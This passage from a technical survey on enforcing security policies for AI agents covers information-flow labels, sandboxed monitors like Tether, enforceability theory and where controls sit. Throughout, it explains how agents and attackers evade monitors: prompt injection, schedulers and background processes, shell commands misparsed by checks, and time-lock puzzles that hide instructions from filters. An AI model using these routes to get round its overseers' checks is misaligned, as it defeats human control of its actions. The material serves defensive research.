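Planning in advance has practical drawbacks. The planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so it needs a full description of what each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add these descriptions to two benchmarks, and treats this as a modest, one-time job. *ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, since a program is usually longer than an ordinary tool call. More fundamentally, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

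### FIDES and its successors

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) relaxes that limit by letting the planning model choose one step at a time and see ordinary results. When a result would raise the context's label, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it raises the context's label, and the policy may then block later actions.

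Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against a basic agent with no checks, and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, no attack that violated the policy succeeded against any design, including the basic agent. The designs differed in how much work they could still do when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
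|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the basic agent under the same checks and 84% for the unprotected one. With GPT-4o the loss is not modest, though Costa and colleagues call it that. A stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, handled the variables better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues chose their own, and these scores can't be compared directly with CaMeL's 77%.

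Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to systems with labels. The protected agent has to finish without help, while the unprotected one takes consequential actions that would need a person's approval in a real product. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, even simple label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

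Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies, so that it can plan to avoid blocked actions. Compared with FIDES, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without any approvals and cut total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is a sensible response to approval fatigue, but if the user endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction, the label no longer stops any of the actions that follow.

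Microsoft has begun to put labels into its products. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as a component of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. GitHub's command-line coding agent has experimental support for labels, but the feature is off by default and does not yet cover every tool. Material from a public code repository counts as public and untrusted, and material from a private one as private and trusted. An agent that has read both cannot post in public. This prevents an attack that researchers demonstrated about a year earlier, in which a request planted in a public repository extracted data from a private one.

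### Tether: run the command first, then decide

CaMeL and FIDES depend on knowing in advance what each tool does with its inputs. That is reasonable for a tool that sends email, but not for one that runs commands on a computer. A command that starts a Python script may read or write any file and contact any server, even if its text mentions none of them. Running the command to see what it does could cause the harm the policy should prevent.

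*Tether*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, avoids this problem by running each command where its effects can be undone.

1. Tether creates a disposable layer over the file system. The command sees the real files, but any changes go into the layer.
2. While the command runs, Tether records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A proxy holds each outgoing network request before it leaves the machine.
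3. Tether translates the recording into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy, even if the two have nothing to do with each other.
4. The monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the labels.
5. If the policy permits everything, Tether makes the changes to the real files and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

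The policy language is part of Lean, so its developers could also have a computer check proofs about their policy.

The tests of Tether used recordings of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system administration tasks, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software engineering tasks set in the systems of ten simulated companies. The agent does only its assigned task in the harmless runs, but in the adversarial runs it also pursues a harmful side task, such as stealing data.

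| | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false blocks, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and seven from contact with undeclared servers. A cautious owner might want to know about those actions. The other 17 came from commands that searched every file, including secret ones. Tether recorded that the agent had read the secrets and blocked what it did next.

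The developers ran the judge model from Anthropic's coding agent on the same recordings. With its default rules, it caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's policy in words, it caught 89.2% and blocked 3.5%, fewer false blocks than Tether. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line did not show what the scripts would do.

That comparison favours Tether because the recordings include only runs that Tether can trace from start to finish. The developers excluded two other kinds of run. In the first, the harm lies in the meaning of what the agent writes, such as malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit. The developers put these runs at 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of LinuxArena, and accept that no formal monitor can handle them. In the second, the agent uses background processes or databases, which Tether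 does not model in detail. A stricter policy that forbids background processes and databases could intercept a further 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% of LinuxArena.

*Tether* gives no counts for the excluded runs and doesn't make clear which totals the percentages refer to. The excluded shares are large whichever totals are used, so blocking 100% of in-scope attacks is a much narrower result than blocking 100% of attacks. The paper also gives no false-block rate for the stricter policy, which would interfere with any ordinary task that needs a database.

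New users should expect lower scores than these, for two reasons. The developers refined the policy by testing successive drafts on benchmark runs, so it is partly fitted to them, and the agents in the recordings could not react to a block. In a separate experiment, a live agent was told to get past the monitor on ten small tasks. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version of Tether and never against the third version, after the developers had fixed the gaps it found.

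### When everything becomes sensitive

The refused message to the grandmother is a small case of what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, in which labels spread until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. The problem is worse with language models than with ordinary programs because any word of the output may depend on any part of the input, so it is safest to assume that each word depends on all of it. In Costa and colleagues' tests, adding checks to the basic agent cut its completed Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%, mostly because a single untrusted message restricted everything that followed.

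Hiding data in variables slows the spread, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that this adds considerable running time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing strict labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source. This would permit more, but limits based on estimates would no longer be guaranteed.

Someone must also be able to lower a label, for example when a parent who is moving house wants the assistant to send a school report to the new school. Kolluri and colleagues' agent asks the user to approve the particular message. They decided against letting users declare private data public in general, because whether it should be shared depends on the situation.

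Later labels can also be wrong if the first ones are. If the parent saves a photograph of the report among the holiday pictures, the photograph may be labelled Public from the start and stay that way. Costa and colleagues usually treat the user's own messages as trusted and public, so a child who types in the marks from memory can have the assistant send them to anyone.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

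In many tasks, such as adding a requested meeting to a calendar, the right steps depend on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues count about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as this type, but only 5% of its office tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks these tasks by design, because a payment requested in a bill and one requested by an attacker both come from untrusted text.

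Costa and colleagues describe a compromise for the calendar task. A quarantined model reads the email and can answer only yes or no when asked whether it requests a meeting. The planning model sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still cause a false appointment, but a yes or no carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction. A choice among eight prepared actions would carry three bits. Costa and colleagues did not enforce such restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the compromise works.

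### Harm that breaks no flow rule

A flow rule restricts where data may go, but an action can follow the rule and still be wrong. *ConfGuard* gives the example of a maintenance agent that reports three cycles of remaining life for a healthy machine. The agent is allowed to make that call, and every value in it comes from an acceptable source, but the report will lead someone to replace a working machine.

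FIDES produced a similar case without any attacker. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so FIDES hid them from the model. The model judged one transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change and the benchmark counted the task as a success, although the model had not read the descriptions.

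Data can also leak without anyone copying it. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers direct flows, but not what an observer can infer from which tools an agent uses and in what order. Suppose the household's policy does not treat purchases as a way of sending data, and the assistant orders a remedial maths book whenever a report shows a poor mark. The bookshop then learns something about the child's marks, though the assistant has sent out no text from the report. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing every such inference would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read anything private.

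## Which restrictions a fixed check can decide

In the bookshop example, no single purchase breaks a rule. Whether a maths book reveals a poor mark depends on what the assistant would have ordered after a good mark, and a monitor that runs while the assistant works records only the orders it actually places. Schneider used cases of this kind in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) to work out what a monitor can enforce.

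### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider considered monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor both belong to this class. Such a monitor has to judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs, which rules out the bookshop case. It also has to judge the run from the steps taken so far. Write $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps, and $P(\sigma)$ for "the run obeys the policy". The policy must then satisfy

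$$\neg P(\sigma)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall \tau:\;\neg P(\sigma[..i]\,\tau)$$

This means that if a run breaks the policy, it has done so by some step $i$, and no later steps $\tau$ can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. Rule A is one because any call that plays a film rated above the user's age breaks it at that step.

In one of Schneider's examples, a policy bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "nothing read yet" and "something read", and blocks all sending in the second. This is the crudest form of Rule B, and it would also block the packing list.

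The method fails, for example, on the rule that a seller must provide a service after a customer pays. No one can say at any step that the seller has broken the rule, because the service might come next. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else in the meantime, but the seller can satisfy that monitor by doing nothing.

Adding a deadline fixes the moment at which the rule is broken, but it doesn't make the rule enforceable. If the seller has one minute, that minute will still run out after the seller is halted. Schneider notes that a limit counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this distinction into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

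A layer that only refuses calls is a poor fit for rules that require an agent to act. Baracaldo mentions a rule that an agent must message an emergency contact if the user is at risk of self-harm. Refusing calls can't produce that message, so another program has to send it after something has recognised the emergency.

### Monitors that hold actions back

A more capable monitor can also insert actions of its own, or suppress an action and report to the program that it succeeded. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such monitors as edit automata. An edit automaton can hold a series of actions until the series is complete and acceptable, then release them all, much as a database handles a transaction.

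This lets it enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do, so the run may pass through unacceptable stages as long as it keeps returning to acceptable ones. One example is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually record an audit.

Even edit automata cannot enforce the rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens, once there are two things to open. A program could open both, then close and reopen the first, close and reopen the second, and repeat this forever. It eventually closes everything it opens, but something is open at every moment, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it is holding back.

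A more practical limit is that a monitor can't postpone its decision on many actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot pretend to send an email, let the program receive the reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. The same limit applies to much of what a household assistant does for people outside the home.

### Ray's theorem

Ray therefore studies a gate that must decide on each action before the action takes effect, in a setting where effects are permanent. To enforce a policy, the gate must let nothing forbidden happen, whatever the agent proposes, and must never block or alter the actions of an agent that is following the policy.

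Let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite histories that have not yet broken policy $P$. For any policy that permits at least one run, Ray proves that

$$P\text{ is enforceable}\iff P\text{ is a safety property and }\mathrm{Good}(P)\in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$$

The last term stands for the sets of histories that a register automaton, a kind of simple program, can recognise. Ray's version has a fixed number of states, a few stored values, and counters, such as one for each person the agent pays. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tests the automaton can apply to those values and counters. $\Pi$ is a list of yes-or-no facts from outside, which the theorem assumes are correct.

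One half of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the recogniser alongside the agent and refuses any action that would take the history out of $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. For the other half, suppose that $P$ is not a safety property. Then some forbidden infinite run could still become a permitted one after any finite number of steps. The gate has no grounds to block any step, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

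Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate refuses the payment, it may block an assistant that would have confirmed it. If it allows the payment, the assistant may never confirm, and the money will already be gone. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but this doesn't work if the confirmation depends on the payment going through. Ray shows that letting the gate substitute a different action or decide at random doesn't help here.

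*CaMeLoT* gets round the problem by checking the agent's whole plan before anything runs. This is possible because CaMeL writes its plan as a program in advance. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states and passes it to a model checker, software that explores every path through them. For a security team's agent, the rule might be that every open ticket is later closed:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{open}\Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\,\text{closed})$$

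$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path" and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". If the plan fails the check, the model checker returns a path that violates the policy, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. This does not contradict Schneider's result, since he explicitly excluded mechanisms that analyse a program before it runs.

The method needs a fixed plan, which many tasks don't allow. It can also reject safe plans, because it treats the number of times a loop repeats as unknown. It verifies that the plan contains the closing call, but not that the ticket system will be working when the call arrives. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a general tradeoff between runtime monitoring and model checking. Monitors that act while the agent runs are the most practical, but their guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead. Model checking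 handles richer rules, but the number of states becomes unmanageable in tasks of realistic size.

### Checking the rules themselves

A developer may also want to know whether a rule can ever refuse anything, because a rule that never does is probably a mistake. Ray shows that whether software can answer this depends on what the rules can count.

A fixed check can decide a daily spending cap on each recipient. The running total only goes up, and the rule compares it with a fixed number, so all totals above the cap can count as one case. Recipients don't affect one another, so the check only needs to examine one. This leaves a finite search, which may take very long but needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. Ray's result also covers a rule that the assistant must send nothing after the user withdraws access, which requires storing only one flag.

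No general method can decide whether a rule ever refuses anything if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Rules in such a language can simulate any computer program, so the question is as hard as whether an arbitrary program ever halts. A household product could unintentionally create this problem by adding a pocket-money balance and a screen-time balance that parents top up and children draw down. Comparisons between counters, such as "spend no more on games than on books", can cause the same problem.

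The gate can still enforce rules like these, because for each purchase it only has to look up the current balances. But the developer no longer has a tool that can check every possible set of rules before the rules are used.

### From strict rules to fuzzy ones

Rule C is a safety property, because the first romantic reply to a 15-year-old breaks it at a definite moment and nothing said later repairs it. But it does not meet the other half of Ray's condition, because nobody has a test on stored facts for whether a reply is romantic.

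Baracaldo's map addresses this second obstacle. One axis runs from strict definitions to fuzzy ones. The other runs from soft mechanisms, which rely on a model, to hard ones, which are deterministic. In content moderation, a list of forbidden words is a strict rule that exact matching can enforce, while "prevent hateful speech" is a fuzzy one that needs a trained model. She considers both pairings sound and sometimes recommends using them together. Her advice to prefer hard mechanisms applies to strict rules that developers leave to soft ones, as in the deleted database case.

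The household rules spread out across the map:

| Rule | What a program can decide | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A: no title rated above the user's age | Whether the rating exceeds the recorded age | Nothing, once the film has a rating |
| B: nothing from school records to outsiders | Whether the assistant read the records before writing | Whether the message reveals anything from them |
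| C: no romantic role-play under 18 | Whether the recorded age is under 18 | Whether the reply is romantic |

A fixed check can decide Rule A only because someone has already made the judgement it depends on. A ratings board can judge once whether a film is too frightening for a nine-year-old and record the result as a number. Nobody can rate a conversation in advance, because the assistant writes its replies during the conversation.

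The best count of how many rules a fixed check can enforce comes from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They found that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks for agents with a narrow job, including tau²-bench. Of those requirements, 95% needed only a simple check, usually on the arguments of a tool call. For example, one rule forbids an airline's AI agent from cancelling a flight that the passenger has already taken.

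Agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules were only in the prompt. Fixed checks removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal gives the agent a clear signal to try something else. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also cut the share of tau²-bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, but that is still too high for a company that can't tolerate a single serious incident.

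However, the 74% comes from a favourable sample, because the three benchmarks that Hong and colleagues analysed were among the few with precise rules. They reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 85% contain no requirement precise enough to verify. Most of those have no written rules, and the rest give goals such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". The share of requirements that a fixed check can decide could be much lower for an assistant that talks freely with children.

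### An exact rule that reads a classifier's label

A developer could try to make Rule C exact by giving the fuzzy part to a classifier and the decision to a policy layer. For a proposed reply $x$, the rule becomes

$$\text{refuse}(x)\iff \text{age}<18\;\wedge\;\text{romantic}(x)=1$$

where the classifier supplies the label $\text{romantic}(x)$. The layer applies this rule perfectly, but if the classifier labels a romantic reply as harmless, the layer lets it through. In Ray's terms, the label is one of the outside facts in $\Pi$. The theorem guarantees correct enforcement if those facts are true, and offers no assurance that they are.

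Errors in the facts add up. Suppose the classifier misses a share $\beta$ of romantic replies, and the system takes a share $\varepsilon$ of children for adults. If the two errors are independent, the share of forbidden replies that reach children is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)(1-\beta)$$

With $\beta$ at 2% and $\varepsilon$ at 5%, both invented figures, nearly 7% get through.

Adding a second classifier and refusing if either one flags a reply may help less than it seems to. If the two classifiers miss shares $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ of the replies that should be blocked, the share that both miss can be anywhere between $\max(0,\beta_1+\beta_2-1)$ and $\min(\beta_1,\beta_2)$, according to Ray's bounds. Two classifiers that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same replies. The false-block rate can rise to the sum of the two classifiers'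 false-block rates.

ShieldAgent is a system of this mixed kind. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), it derives logical rules from policy documents and evaluates them with both deterministic tests and a language model's judgements. Hong and colleagues class it as probabilistic for that reason. Baracaldo reports that an attack called FragFuse defeated ShieldAgent and two other defences that depend on language models.

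The fixed part is still useful. It applies the classifier only to children, so a parent can write a love story without being wrongly blocked. It can refuse when the classifier crashes or the age is missing, and the assistant's model can't override the refusal. It can also extend the effect of one detection, for instance by ending role-play for the evening after the first flagged reply. One of Ray's example policies forbids emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. The fixed part checks the list, and the policy allows personal information in emails to listed recipients, so the classifier's errors in detecting it matter only for everyone else.

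### Can a filter for text ever be reliable?

A better classifier would reduce the misses. Two theoretical papers argue that no filter of a certain kind can eliminate them.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) separate rules about the form of a text, such as a list of banned words, from rules about its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, the result that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. A filter therefore can't reliably tell whether an arbitrary piece of code is malicious. They concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

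Their second argument applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user asks for, that the user can decode the answer, and that the filter receives the answer but not the code. It also counts a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden. For any text the filter permits, some code turns a forbidden text into it, so the permitted text might be a forbidden one in coded form. To be consistent, the filter has to permit everything or nothing.

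Glukhov and colleagues accept that this strict result doesn't cover filters that examine the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The first argument still applies to such filters, and users can still get past them by assembling a forbidden text from separate, innocent answers. The second argument matters little in practice for Rule C, because a teenager looking for romance probably doesn't want to read it in code, and the rule is far more likely to fail through ordinary misses.

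Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from a different assumption, that a filter has to be much faster than the model it protects. Otherwise, they reason, one might as well use the filter in place of the model. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

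where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. The security of the puzzle rests on the assumption that everyone else has to carry out $t$ squarings one after another. An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in a prompt, so that the model has time to uncover it and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell apart from the innocent ones.

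The proof uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real thefts. That is a fair warning, but the theorem shows only that some possible model defeats every fast filter, not that today's models do.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's output, and this one holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies to harm that is hard to judge from the text, such as a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to determine. Rule C seems closer to the easy case, since an adult reading a transcript can usually tell a romance from an adventure story.

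Both papers' results apply to filters that work only with text going in or coming out. They don't cover the probe in Anthropic's cascade, which reads the model's internal numbers, but that doesn't guarantee the probe works. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the matter as a security problem and using access controls to keep untrusted text away from tools and data. Neither result weakens a fixed check on a tool call, because the check doesn't depend on how anyone words the request.

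### Swapping a fuzzy rule for a stricter one

Defenders of fixed checks have another reply, which goes back to Schneider. If a stricter policy $P'$ implies the policy $P$ that one actually wants,

$$P'\Rightarrow P$$

then a monitor that enforces $P'$ also enforces $P$. Label-based systems already rely on this when they stop an assistant that has read a school report from writing to outsiders at all. The payment rule has a strict substitute too. "No payment until the parent has confirmed it" is a safety property, and it costs the family only the purchases that come up while the parent is unreachable.

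This only works if the implication holds, and for many rules that look strict, it doesn't. A list of banned romantic words is exact and easy to enforce, but a reply can be romantic without using any of them. The list would also block a homework question about *Romeo and Juliet*, so it is neither stricter nor looser than Rule C.

Two substitute rules do guarantee Rule C. The developer can end open conversation for anyone under 18, as some products have done, or limit the assistant to a fixed set of replies that people have read beforehand, much as film raters review films in advance. Glukhov and colleagues, who discuss the second option as "prompt templates", acknowledge that it in effect turns the model into a very large lookup table, and that checking every combination of entries could take an unreasonable amount of work.

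Schneider warns that a stricter policy may forbid much of what the original allowed, and that at the extreme it forbids everything. If one message in a hundred to a child would break Rule C, ending open conversation blocks 99 harmless messages for each forbidden one, including the homework hints and ghost stories that were the reason for having the assistant. A product sold as a companion would lose nearly all its value, while a menu might work almost as well for one that mainly plays films and sets timers.

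Both substitutes also require the system to identify which users are children. The only version of Rule C without this requirement is one that bans open conversation for everyone.

### Evidence that would settle it

One way to test whether a fixed check can decide a rule is to have several programmers independently turn the written rule into code, then run all the versions on new cases. If the versions agree with one another and with what the rule's author wanted, the rule is precise enough for a fixed check. For a rule like C, careful human readers could label a set of new transcripts instead. If they often disagree, a classifier has no correct answer to learn, and the rule needs rewriting.

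Finding out how many rules are strict more widely would require repeating Hong and colleagues' count on products with open conversation, using the rules that parents and companies actually set. To choose between a classifier and a stricter substitute, researchers would have to run both on the same children's conversations and report how many forbidden replies the classifier missed, including when users kept trying to get them, and how many useful conversations the substitute prevented. None of the studies described here has made that comparison.

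## Whether every action reaches the check

Rule A, the age limit on films, is the easiest of the household rules for a fixed check to decide, but it protects the nine-year-old only if every film has to pass the check before it starts. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, notes that even default-deny can't stop an action that never reaches the check, because there is no request to refuse.

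### Fifteen routes and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to measure which of an agent's actions a control really checks. They list 15 routes by which an agent can act:

- Calls to tool servers, the separate programs that provide tools. The call may travel over HTTP, through a pipe to a program on the same machine, over another local channel, or from inside another tool.
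- Work by the harness itself. A tool may only compute something in memory, or it may open files and connections directly. The harness may also start a program and wait for it, or start one that keeps running afterwards.
- Connections that aren't tool calls, either straight to the network or to a helper program on the same machine.
- Work handed to another agent, or to a scheduler that runs it later.
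- Effects that the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call, messages to a tool server other than calls, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

An action counts as checked if its route crosses the control. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks the route, and as bypassed if neither happens. Toyoda and colleagues worked out which of these applies to each route under eight placements of the control. The last placement is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to use files and the network.

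| Where the control sits | Routes checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | Content of the call |
| The same, with other network exits blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | Content of the call |
| The same, with local tool servers behind the gateway too | 3 | 1 | 4 | Content of the call |
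| The harness's own permission rules | 5 | 0 | 1 | Tool, arguments, session |
| Those rules plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | Arguments |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | File paths, addresses, process history |

Going by documentation, they put Progent, AgentSpec, CaMeL and FIDES in the second-to-last row. Gateways make up the largest group of products they classified.

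Five routes bypass a check placed anywhere outside the kernel, so combining several such checks doesn't help. The routes are files and connections that a tool opens directly, requests through local helper programs, jobs left with a scheduler, programs that outlive the call that started them, and requests from a tool server. For example, the assistant might set the home's scheduler to start a film at nine o'clock. A policy layer may check the call that creates the job, but at nine the scheduler starts the film without a call from the assistant.

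### What the experiments measured

The experiments tested only four of the 15 routes: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through a pipe, operations that the harness carries out directly, and direct network connections. The rest of the table, including every entry that depends on set-up, is derived from the designs. The list of routes came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, so it may well be incomplete.

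For each placement, Toyoda and colleagues had a real harness replay the same 15 actions, with no language model involved. They compared the control's own log with the record from a separate sensor in the kernel. Before each run, the control had to refuse a test action, because a control that was still starting up would look like one that actions bypass.

Permission rules in the harness and a gateway in front of it checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. In the kernel run, a control called ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed the eighth and all seven tool calls.

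Toyoda and colleagues somewhat overstate the result here when they say the runs confirmed their predictions, because they had predicted that a control in the kernel would check both kinds of tool call. They explain that a kernel control checks only the operations for which its developers have installed a hook, a piece of code that runs when the operation occurs. A kernel control could therefore check thirteen routes, but a real product may check far fewer. Toyoda and colleagues did not run the two set-ups together, but the combination would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, missing only a network message of a type for which ActPlane had no hook.

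They also warn that "checked" does not mean the decision was right. A gateway that allows every call would get a perfect score for the calls that pass through it.

### Seeing everything and understanding it

The last column of the table shows what information a check loses when it moves down to the kernel. A gateway receives a call that names the play tool and the film. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controls of this kind, explains that the kernel receives requests such as "connect" and "write", with no indication that they amount to sending an email. The specification therefore treats kernel controls as a backstop and does not accept them alone for decisions that depend on context. *AgentKernel* (2026) adds that a file write the user wanted and one caused by a planted instruction look identical at that level.

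Some rules can be enforced without knowing what an action means. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,361 rules from 64 software projects' instruction files for coding agents. By the paper's count, the kernel could enforce 45% of them, such as "run the tests before committing". Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned reasoning or style.

They then tested 38 of the enforceable rules on 114 violations and 76 permitted runs. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while a judge model, pattern matching on tool calls, and FIDES each detected between 34% and 40%. The test favors ActPlane, because in two thirds of the violations the forbidden act happened inside a script or another program, where a check on tool calls cannot inspect it. The systems did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane also mishandled 18 of the 76 permitted runs,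 mostly because a language model had translated the written rules too broadly. It slowed the work by 1.9% to 8.4%.

*AgentKernel* proposes using both levels. A check on the tool call uses what the agent is doing and why to determine which system operations the tool should need. The kernel receives that list before the tool starts and blocks all other operations. In the household, a tool for converting photographs would get access to the photographs but no network connection, whatever its code tried to do.

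### Checks that misread a command

A check can also examine an action and wrongly allow it. Coding agents, for example, run shell commands, which are lines of text that an interpreter turns into actions. The check may approve a command based on one reading of the text, and the interpreter may then parse it differently.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the checks of eight coding agents on a range of commands, and separately ran each command in an isolated container to record its effects. All eight checks approved some commands that broke the policy. In one set of 55 harmful commands, built from programs normally used to look at files, each check approved between 9 and 47. In one product, approval also switched off a sandbox (an enclosure limiting what a program can reach) that would have contained the harm. Li chose the commands to expose faults in the checks, so these figures don't show how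 often such faults occur in ordinary work.

Li addresses this by interpreting each command only once. A program called ShellPlan turns the text into a list of programs and arguments, checks the list, and runs exactly that list. It approved none of 4,174 harmful commands. Agents using it completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 without it, and smaller models accounted for most of the loss. Tether avoids the same problem by inferring a command's effects from its system calls instead of its text.

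Operators can also isolate the command so that a misreading does less damage. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that a rule about a command's text "isn't a security boundary around the program", and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the sandbox has to restrict both files and network, because a compromised agent could send private files out over an open network or use open file access to tamper with the system and gain network access. The sandbox's limits also apply to any program that the command starts. By default, however, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code warns the user and runs commands without it. This is the opposite of default-deny, and users have to change a setting to make Claude Code refuse instead.

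### Facts and approvals that go out of date

Suppose the 15-year-old may spend $10 a day, has spent $9, and asks for two $1 purchases at the same moment from two devices. The layer checks each against a total of $9 and allows both, so the day's spending reaches $11. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) uses a similar example to define stale authorisation, in which a system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. Human approval lengthens the time between the check and the purchase. A parent may approve a purchase an hour after the request, when the money has already been spent on something else.

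To fix this, the layer has to make sure the facts behind its decision still hold when the action takes effect. It can reserve the dollar when it allows the purchase, or check the total again just before paying. A single lock on the whole system would also work, but then a purchase waiting for a parent's approval could delay other requests, such as playing cartoons.

A pause for approval can hold back one action while another, proposed at the same time, goes ahead. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found this fault in all five that can pause for approval before an action. For example, if the assistant proposes a purchase and a message announcing it, the message may go out while the parent is still deciding. The fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 live runs designed to look for it. It did not occur on ordinary customer-service tasks, because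 the models made their changes one at a time. Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework that holds every effect until the decision arrives, but its guarantee again depends on every effect passing through it.

### Sub-agents without the policy

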